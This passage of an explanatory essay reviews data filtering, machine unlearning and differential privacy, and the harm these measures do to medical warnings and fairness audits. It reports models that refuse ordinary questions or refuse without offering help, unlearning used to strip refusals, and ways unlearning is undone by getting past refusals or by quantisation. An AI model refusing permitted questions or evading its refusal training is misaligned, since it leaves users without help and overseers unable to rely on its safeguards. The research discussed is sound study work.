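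Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while doing less damage to ability in biology. For the largest models, the researchers calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with only one seven-thousandth of the computing, and as well as the document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

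These models still answered medical questions, but the token-filtered models' correctness scores fell by a factor of at least ten on questions that people often type into search engines. Some answers were gibberish, such as the statement that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as one model's claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can therefore still alarm or mislead someone who asks about a danger, unless the developer also teaches it when not to answer.

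### Refusing a question and judging its danger

Rathi and Radford next trained each of their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. Refusing a health question counted as correct because medicine stood in for a dangerous subject.

- After token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
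- After token masking, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and it also continued to answer ordinary ones.
- After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

The doubling is surprising, but Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise questions about a subject it knows little about just by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is toxic in a particular sentence. This would explain why removing a field can make refusal easier while removing toxic text makes abuse harder to recognise. It doesn't obviously explain why the document-filtered model did worse than a model with no filter.

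All text from the missing field is unfamiliar to a filtered model, so unfamiliarity is of little use for telling one part of the field from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes on models' activations. The probes separated medical from nonmedical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in the filtered models they did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer can't teach a filtered model to respond differently to different parts of the missing field.

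A model may therefore be able to detect that a question lies outside its knowledge but not distinguish a serious danger from a trivial one. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot what they have just swallowed, and 50 of them need emergency treatment. A model trained on toxicology can pick out most of the 50. A model that can only identify the question as medical has to treat all 1,000 people alike, as the blind risk score did with the 1,000 defendants. It can send everyone to a poison helpline, which protects the 50 but leads to 950 needless calls, or it can refuse everyone without offering help. Rathi and Radford's test can score both responses as correct refusals.

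Nobody has measured this harm in practice. The evidence for it comes from small models and from a comparison between two medical specialties rather than between mild and severe emergencies. Developers who filter out dangerous knowledge target much less than the whole of medicine, so a filtered chatbot would normally still know basic first aid. The risk is greatest where dangerous and protective facts appear in the same documents, as they do for poisons.

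Developers may be able to recover some of the lost judgment. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information in the prompt, so a developer could supply vetted emergency guidance when a question calls for it. They also suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of the more dangerous material. Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, and they found that a developer could add the missing knowledge back without training from scratch. The doctor with access to the complete model would benefit, but a parent using the public version would depend on the system detecting that the question called for emergency guidance.

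## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to know before training what to leave out. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it avoids a new training run that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer collects a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set on which it should perform as well as before. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

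*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed unlearning as a way to remove private information that a language model had memorised. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They published several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry so developers could check what a model still knew. To avoid spreading dangerous material, they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the real hazards. Unlearning guided by these questions therefore deliberately removes some knowledge that has legitimate uses. For example, the questions cover viral vectors, which gene therapy relies on, because the researchers judged that the general public gains little from knowing about them. They mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols,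 out of the questions.

### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training makes the texts in the training data more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to continuation y after prompt x, gradient ascent minimises

L = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

Training a model to lower the log-probability of a text has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Lowering the probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million counts as much as lowering it from one in 100 to one in 10,000, even though at one in 10,000 the model has in practice already lost the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the training steps don't shrink as the text becomes improbable. The weights keep changing, and the model soon produces gibberish.

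Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This objective can't fall below zero. Each text pushes on the weights as in gradient ascent, but with its push multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If β is 1, the multiplier starts at 1, drops to 0.67 when the text is half as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. Texts that the model has already lost therefore have little further effect. In a test with invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of them, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

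Li and colleagues' own method, now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the activations instead of lowering the probability of particular texts. In its usual form, it minimises

L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is their original values. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards a random vector u, scaled by c, that later layers can't use. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for harmless text near their original values.

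### What the retain set protects and what it misses

Developers usually also add a retain term to gradient ascent and NPO. The term either continues ordinary training on the retain set or penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on that set. In all three methods, it protects what the retain set contains and whatever the model handles in a similar way. When developers want a model to unlearn hazardous biology, the retain set is often general text from Wikipedia. The usual check for lost knowledge is MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Few of these questions concern microbiology, so a model can lose much of its microbiology with almost no change in its score.

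*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measured this loss with 100 harmless biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. The table shows the percentage that Zephyr-7B, an open model, answered correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Harmless questions on nearby topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.9 | 58.7 | 98 |
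| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 47 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 45.6 | 47.4 | 67 |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point, but it lowered the score on questions about topics near the hazardous ones by 51 points. SimNPO preserved more of this nearby knowledge but also more of the hazardous knowledge.

An AI model wrote the questions, and no human expert checked the biology set. The original models answered 98 to 100 percent of it correctly, compared with 72 to 75 percent of high-school and college biology questions, so the set is probably easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended. The wording may also have given away some answers, so part of the drop may reflect a lost ability to use such clues. However, a human expert approved a similar set on cybersecurity, on which RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 96 to 46 percent.

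A retain set that covers harmless uses of the same ideas might seem to solve the problem. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built one with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. They trained models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful half. An AI judge scored the harm in answers to harmful requests and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, both from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

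| | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Trained on the harmless half and on refusals, never on harmful answers | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 |

With this closely matched retain set, RMU and SimNPO kept most of the helpfulness but left some of the harm. The model in the last row, which never saw the harmful half, did better on both measures. This supports filtering over unlearning when the developer has the choice, though the evidence comes from a small extra round of training rather than a model's full training. The concepts also involve moderate harms such as fraud, and the test questions closely follow the training texts.

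Later papers describe the same difficulty. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "concept bleeding". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with a somewhat better balance than RMU, but still finds a clear trade-off.

### The search for knowledge holes

A fixed set of questions can only find losses that its designers thought of. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for others. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

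- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates accidental losses from the ones the developer wanted.

Ko and colleagues looked for gaps in knowledge close to the forget set by taking keywords from the harmful texts and having a language model write harmless questions about them. A text on mixing explosives might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. An AI judge graded the answers from 1 to 10, and those that scored 1 were typically incomplete or gibberish.

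To find failures further from the forget set, the researchers trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. They rewarded it most when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish, and gave it a bonus for variety. They kept only the questions with the highest reward, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and any that overlapped with the forget set.

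| Method | Nearby questions with very poor answers | Distant questions with very poor answers | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain training and random answers to harmful prompts | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| NPO, with retain training | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
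| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The original models gave very poor answers to at most 1 percent of the questions in any set.

The 98.7 percent figure is 74 of 75 questions, and those questions were in the set because the model had already failed them. It doesn't measure how often a user would get a bad answer, since a long enough search could fill such a list even for a model that failed one question in a thousand. The search does show that these failures exist and that MMLU scores barely reflected them. "Distant" is also a loose description for RMU, because the 75 questions were close in meaning to the nearby ones. One of the failures was a general question about how virology relates to other sciences.

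The nearby questions are a better guide because Ko and colleagues wrote them without knowing which ones the unlearned models would fail. But the rates apply to questions built around words from harmful texts, and such questions are a small part of what people ask.

The experiment also shows that a retain set can protect only a narrow range of knowledge. For the three methods other than RMU, the retain set was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After unlearning, the models did slightly better on TruthfulQA, but a third to three quarters of their answers to the nearby questions had become very poor.

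### Why repairs opened new holes

Ko and colleagues tried two repairs on the model that had learned random answers to harmful prompts. They first trained it on the questions it had failed. This removed all the very poor answers to nearby questions, but it also brought back forgotten material. The share of harmful answers to forget-set prompts rose from zero to 10 percent in one version of the repair and to 90 percent in the other. A new search still found more questions that the model failed. In the 10 percent version, 65.5 percent of the newly found questions got very poor answers.

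The other repair was to add failed questions to the retain set and unlearn again from the original model. The researchers did this three times, with a new search after each round.

| | Harmful answers | Very poor answers to nearby questions | Very poor answers to newly found distant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unlearning | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
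| Round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The retain set in each round included 100 of the 161 nearby questions. In round 2, the model gave very poor answers to about 105 of the 161, so at least 44 of those must have been in that round's retain set.

The likely reason is that harmful and harmless knowledge share weights. The forgetting objective has to change those weights enough to remove the harmful answers, so if the retain set blocks one change, training makes another that damages something else. Restoring the old weights brings back both the harmless and the harmful answers. Ko and colleagues suggest predicting which knowledge is at risk before unlearning starts, but don't yet have a way to do it.

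Even a developer who has the forget set and knows the unlearning method may find it hard to predict the side effects. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The loss in mathematical ability varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that small differences left by the training order grow exponentially during gradient ascent. Two similar models can therefore end up far apart, and at most one of them can match a model that never saw the forget set. The proof covers only methods that use no retain set, but it suggests that the results of a side-effect test on one model may not apply to another trained in a different order.

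### Effects on refusals

Unlearning can also change when a model refuses. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used it to remove refusals rather than knowledge, because some products, such as medical chatbots, need a model that refuses less in one area. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that two models refused before and after the researchers removed refusals on general safety topics.

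| Prompts | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 → 36.6 | 98.0 → 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 → 10.0 | 93.0 → 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 → 39.5 | 100 → 62.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 → 16.7 | 41.7 → 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 → 9.5 | 32.0 → 25.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 → 34.5 | 51.5 → 10.5 |

Refusals fell in every area, while general knowledge hardly changed. Mushtaq and colleagues describe this as emergent misalignment, in which a narrow intervention causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Both models also refused fewer harmless prompts, which was a welcome change. When the target was cybersecurity, the effect spread mostly to safety prompts. This matches what they found in Mistral's early layers, where the safety concept overlapped with all the others and cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. Adding refusals from the affected areas to the retain set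 restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity, but brought its refusal rate on bias back only to 56.5 percent.

The study's forget set consisted of refusals, so the study doesn't show that removing dangerous knowledge weakens refusals. But a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge could include refusals by accident if they assembled the forget set with a tool like LESS, which tended to confuse unsafe examples with refusals in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

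Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, found that removing information can weaken refusals. Sweeney taught small models secret codes linked to invented projects, trained them to refuse requests connected with those projects, and then removed the codes. Sweeney measured how strongly the models preferred refusing to complying. A score of 0 means that removal left this preference unchanged, and 1 means that it matched the preference of a model with the same safety training that had never learned the codes. Gradient ascent made the codes harder to recover, but in a model with 1.5 billion parameters it produced an average score of −43.4, even though its objective included a term for preserving refusals. NPO scored −1.33. RMU scored close to zero, but only because it had little effect overall, and the codes remained recoverable.

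Sweeney's explanation is that safety training leaves a model near a minimum of the safety loss, which measures how badly it refuses. A large update from there usually raises the loss, and nothing in the forgetting objective steers the update in a direction that keeps it low. The scores don't translate into a rate of harmful answers, and the main experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. No one has shown the same effect with real records, but if it occurred, a model could become less guarded about a person whose details a company had removed, though it would no longer have those details.

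### Would an unlearned model still warn a user?

Someone who mixes two cleaning products in a small bathroom needs to know that the fumes may be poisonous. There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of whether a model still gives that warning after unlearning, or still warns about a dangerous drug interaction or the signs of a serious infection. The concern is based on measured losses of related knowledge.

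Unlearning poses the clearest risk in principle with household fumes, because people can use the same information to avoid the fumes or to produce them. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) points out that dangerous chemical knowledge is hard to define, since a familiar product like bleach becomes hazardous when someone misuses it or combines it with something else. A developer can delete a synthesis route for a nerve agent without affecting household safety advice, but deleting the fact that two cleaning products react also removes the model's ability to warn about it.

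The closest evidence on drug interactions comes from Ko and colleagues. One of their forget sets covered drug abuse, banned substances and weapons. Models that unlearned this set with the three gradient methods gave very poor answers to between 31.7 and 75.2 percent of nearby questions. Ko and colleagues don't report how many of those questions concerned medicines.

The evidence on infections is mixed. RMU halved Zephyr's score on Diamant and colleagues' harmless questions, but those covered topics such as molecular mechanisms and diagnostic principles. On high-school and college biology, which is nearer to what a worried parent needs, the score fell only from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. When the researchers applied RMU to Llama 3 themselves, the score on the same subjects fell from 74.7 to 37.9 percent. Whether a model can still give basic health advice after RMU may therefore depend on the model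 and the settings.

A frightened user is likely to name the poison or disease, which could make an unlearned model's answer worse if that name is in the forget set. *BLUR* (2025) found that unlearned models gave much less information in answer to a harmless question when the same prompt also asked about forgotten material. Its questions covered Harry Potter and celebrities as well as hazardous subjects. *RA²* (2026) proposes a medical version, in which the name of a virus appears as a wrong answer to a question about scars. Neither test involves a request for a warning, but the same weakness could leave a user without one in an emergency.

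A fluent wrong answer, like those Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave, may reassure someone who needs a doctor, whereas a user who gets gibberish can at least see that they should look elsewhere. Models unlearned with NPO produce more sensible text than those unlearned with gradient ascent, which makes them better products but could also make their mistakes harder to notice.

### The public's benefit and the users' cost

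A developer might remove facts about toxic gases from a model to prevent accidents and self-harm at home. This could backfire, because the people who no longer get warnings about those gases would be the ones the developer wanted to protect. Removing knowledge of biological weapons, by contrast, is meant to protect the potential victims of an attack. If the model then fails to warn a user about an infection, the removal has harmed the user but hasn't backfired.

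The benefit to the public is also less certain than a low score on hazardous questions suggests. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning adds protection because a model can't reveal what it doesn't know, even to someone who gets past its refusals. But *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that many unlearning methods mask knowledge without removing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory. *SoSBench* (2025) tested RMU with harmful scientific requests and found that it made models slightly safer, mainly by making them worse at biology.

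An invented example shows what comparing the injuries unlearning prevents with those it causes would require. Suppose unlearning lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would injure 100,000 people by one in 10,000. That prevents ten injuries a year on average. Suppose also that a million users a year ask about an exposure for which a warning matters, that unlearning spoils 1 percent of the warnings, and that one in 1,000 of the affected users is injured as a result. That causes ten injuries a year, which cancels the benefit. All five numbers are unknown for any real model. A larger possible attack would strengthen the case for unlearning, and a popular chatbot with many medical users would weaken it.

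The case for unlearning is strongest for specialised knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe and that few ordinary users need, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. It is weakest for knowledge about everyday chemicals and medicines, where accidents are common and misuse can hurt only a few people at a time. Li and colleagues warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest giving approved professionals access to the full model.

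Unlearning also has to be better than the alternatives. In Kale and Harris's test, the model trained to refuse harmful requests was almost as helpful as the one treated with RMU and gave less harmful answers, though the test didn't include determined attackers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a related method that leaves hazardous knowledge in the model but marks it, so that the model refuses dangerous questions and still answers harmless ones on the same subject. The paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than the unlearning and refusal methods it compared. Such a model keeps the facts that a warning depends on, but anyone who defeats the marking can also reach the dangerous facts.

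## Privacy protections that reduce accuracy or hide harm

Unlearning tries to remove private details after a model has memorised them, whereas differential privacy limits beforehand how much a model can reveal about any one person. Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, which lowers accuracy, usually most for small groups. Privacy law can also stop an organisation from recording its customers' race or religion, which makes discrimination against them hard to detect.

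### What differential privacy promises

Consider two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a certain person's record. A randomised algorithm M is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of results S, whichever dataset includes the person. In other words, taking part changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Researchers call ε (epsilon) the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. Methods for training neural networks usually add a tiny constant, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows for rare exceptions.

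Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's record is in the data. The table shows how sure the outsider could become, in the worst case, after seeing the result.

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Outsider's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Differential privacy limits how much a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them, but it still allows others to learn facts about people in general. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker's health, including smokers who never took part.

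### Why small groups lose more accuracy

Suppose a hospital publishes how many patients in each of two groups had to return within a month. Adding one patient changes a count by at most one, so the hospital can satisfy differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, to each count. If ε is 0.1, each published count is off by ten patients on average.

| Group | Patients | Returned | Average error in the count | Average error in the rate |
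|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.1 points |
| Small | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 points |

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person, so a count of 20 needs as much noise as a count of 2,000. An error of ten patients therefore matters much more for the small group than for the large one. If the hospital investigates whenever a group's rate exceeds 10 percent, it will certainly notice the problem in the large group, but there is an 18 percent chance that the noise will hide it in the small one.

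Training a neural network privately adds another source of error. An ordinary network learns by calculating a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers describing how to change the weights to predict that example better. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), alters this in two steps. It first clips each gradient g to a maximum length C:

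g′ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how much one person's data can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

Clipping mostly affects people whom the model predicts badly, because their gradients are large. Suppose a simple model learns one number, the amount to add to a standard drug dose. Ninety patients need no addition and ten need 10 mg. Each patient pulls the estimate towards the amount they need, with a force equal to the distance between the two. Without clipping, the forces balance at 1 mg, where 90 × 1 equals 10 × 9. If the developer clips every pull at 1, they balance at about 0.11 mg, where 90 × 0.11 equals about 10 × 1. The estimate was already too low for the ten patients, and clipping removes most of their influence on it. Raising the limit to 9 would restore the original estimate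 but require nine times as much noise for the same privacy.

A real network can learn separate predictions for different groups, but it has to learn them from clipped gradients, and each training step uses some of the privacy budget. Training may therefore have to stop before the network has learned much about a small group.

### Whether better methods close the gap

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) used DP-SGD to train a classifier to recognise gender in photographs. The classifier was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than when they trained it without differential privacy. They found similar losses for underrepresented groups in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis, and attributed them to both gradient clipping and added noise.

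*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposed an early remedy that adjusted the clipping to change how much each group's examples contribute, so that privacy would reduce accuracy by about the same amount for every group. This requires the developer to know who belongs to which group, and privacy rules often restrict that information.

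Later work suggests that the gap is common. Research surveyed in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that it can appear even when groups differ only slightly in size, and even with loose privacy guarantees. Some researchers had hoped to close the gap by choosing training settings for the private model instead of reusing those chosen for an ordinary model. In the paper's experiments, this often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap.

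*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically traces the unequal loss of accuracy between groups to clipping, unequal numbers of examples, and differences in how strongly each group's features show up in the data. If that holds for larger networks, making the groups the same size would not be enough to even out the loss, because a group with fainter features could still lose more.

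Another approach, adaptive clipping, changes the limit during training. In the dose example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the noise but also shrink the estimate to about 0.01 mg, leaving the ten patients with almost no influence. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit. This prevents the worst cases, though a higher minimum means more noise for everybody.

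Developers can narrow the accuracy gap but can't yet count on closing it. Whether private training harms a group overall depends on how much the group gains from privacy. Someone with an unusual record is often easier to recognise in a dataset, so members of small groups may both need the protection most and lose the most accuracy from it.

### Private dosing models for warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much can cause dangerous bleeding and too little can lead to a stroke. The right dose varies greatly between patients and depends partly on their genes, so researchers have built models that predict it from genetic markers, age, weight and other facts.

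*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that a model that predicts drug doses can reveal patients' genetic information. In an attack the researchers call model inversion, someone who has the model and knows a patient's dose and basic details infers the patient's likely genetic markers. The researchers then built versions of the model with differential privacy and tested them in simulated clinical trials. A small enough privacy budget stopped the attack, but it also made the doses less accurate and raised the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. They concluded that the methods of the time could not balance privacy and usefulness.

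The attack works mainly because genes affect the dose in everyone, including patients whose records never went into the model. Differential privacy does not promise to hide general facts like this one or the link between smoking and cancer. A private model that stops the attack has probably lost part of the relationship between genes and dose, which doctors need to choose the dose. A hospital could protect patients better by controlling who can see the model and patients' doses.

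The study is old, the patients were simulated, and better methods or more data might reduce the risk, but it remains a clear example of how privacy protections can do more than inconvenience people. They benefit patients whose genetic markers stay secret and put those who take the dose at risk. When these are the same patients, they would face a possible stroke in exchange for avoiding a possible leak, which few would choose if asked.

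### Lending without a record of race

American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The bank examiners' manual, FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), lists exceptions for monitoring required by law, some special credit programmes, and a lender's voluntary tests of its own compliance. Federal law requires lenders to collect this information for most home loans, so researchers can compare mortgage approvals by race, but nobody has a record of applicants' race for most credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

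The ban prevents anyone from directly measuring how lenders' blind models treat each group. Hospitals could correct Black patients' waiting times for kidneys because their records showed who was Black, but a lender that discovered a similar error would not know whom to compensate.

Auditors therefore estimate race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

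P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(q | s) · P(g | q)

where the sum runs over every group q. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If an area is home to one in 100,000 of the country's Black people and four in 100,000 of its white people, a person there with this surname has a 20 percent chance of being Black. In an area where those figures are reversed, the chance is 80 percent. The formula assumes that surname tells you nothing about address once you know a person's race.

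BISG often fails to identify Black people who live in mostly white areas and have surnames common among white people. Such mistakes can distort an audit in either direction. As an illustration, a hypothetical lender rejects 30 percent of its 1,000 Black applicants and 10 percent of its 1,000 white applicants.

| How the auditor labels applicants | Rejected, labelled Black | Rejected, labelled white | Measured gap |
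|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Mislabels 200 people in each group at random | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Labels as Black only the 500 Black applicants in mostly Black areas | 40% | 13% | 27 points |

Random errors in guessing applicants' race mix the groups and hide part of the gap in rejection rates. In the last row, the lender rejects 40 percent of Black applicants from mostly Black areas and 20 percent of those from elsewhere. The auditor fails to identify the applicants from elsewhere, who make up half of the Black applicants, and so overstates the gap. Using the probabilities of each race as weights, instead of giving each person a single label, reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

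The method also doesn't help identify gender, so auditors use first names, as they did for the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied. Names and addresses are weak evidence of disability or sexual orientation, so an audit of this kind could miss a lender's discrimination on either basis.

### American lending rules in late 2026

Until April 2026, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", which made lenders liable for unjustified disparate impact even if they meant no harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, then removed the test. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the Act refers only to discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and contains no language about effects. A neutral criterion that stands in for race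 now breaks the regulation only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people by race.

The amendments keep the ban on asking about race and sex, so lenders still generally cannot record these attributes. But lenders now have less reason to estimate them, because an unintended disparity no longer creates liability under this regulation. The overcharging of women that Coots and colleagues found would now be much harder to challenge. Some commenters on the proposal asked the agency to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use proxy analysis, such as BISG, to check their own compliance. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will also stop using disparate-impact statistics under the Act.

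The CFPB uses blindness to race as an argument against measuring effects. It worries that lenders who are liable for the effects of their policies will consider race when designing them, in order to avoid lawsuits, and it sees this as contrary to the Act. The concern is realistic, because a lender can hardly narrow a racial gap without looking at race at some stage. But a rule could let lenders look at race to check a finished model while forbidding them to use it to decide on an application. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, many on the ground that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI models.

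The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

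Other laws still cover unintended discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows claims based on effects. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that lenders are challenging it because they say it pushes them towards race-conscious choices. More data on small-business loans will also become available under the CFPB's revised reporting rule, with compliance due from 1 January 2028. Congress ordered this reporting partly to help enforce fair-lending law.

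### The European exception for detecting bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so a developer can usually test for gender bias more easily than for racial bias.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to examine their datasets for bias, as van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Companies might be unable to do this without data that privacy law restricts, so Article 10(5) created an exception that let them process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in these systems.

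The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. An organisation that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
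- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
- It doesn't transmit the data to other parties or let them gain access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The main change is that the exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting services. These newly covered organisations may use the exception only for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article allows them to look for such bias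 but does not require it.

Privacy advocates have been wary of such processing. The National Law Review reports that the EU's two data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for it to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for both groups. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, still lists the processing of special categories of personal data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards.

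Two of the conditions that protect people's data may also make harm harder to find. If other parties are not allowed to access the data, an outside auditor may be unable to check the provider's account of its system. Once the provider has deleted the data, it can't easily tell whether the bias has returned after an update or a change in who uses the system.

### The case against collecting

The strongest reasons for not recording race or religion come from history. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died. In the United States, the Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans that helped the army plan their removal to camps. The officials who collected this information did not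 intend these uses. Consent and legal safeguards at the time of collection offer little protection if a later government changes the law.

Ordinary misuse is more likely. Hackers can steal a database, and a company can fail and sell its records. A lender that records applicants' race for an audit might also let it influence lending decisions. An inspector can fairly easily see whether an application form asks about race, but proving what the lender did with the answer is much harder. A ban on collecting the data is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on using it, which is a good reason to prefer a collection ban where regulators are weak.

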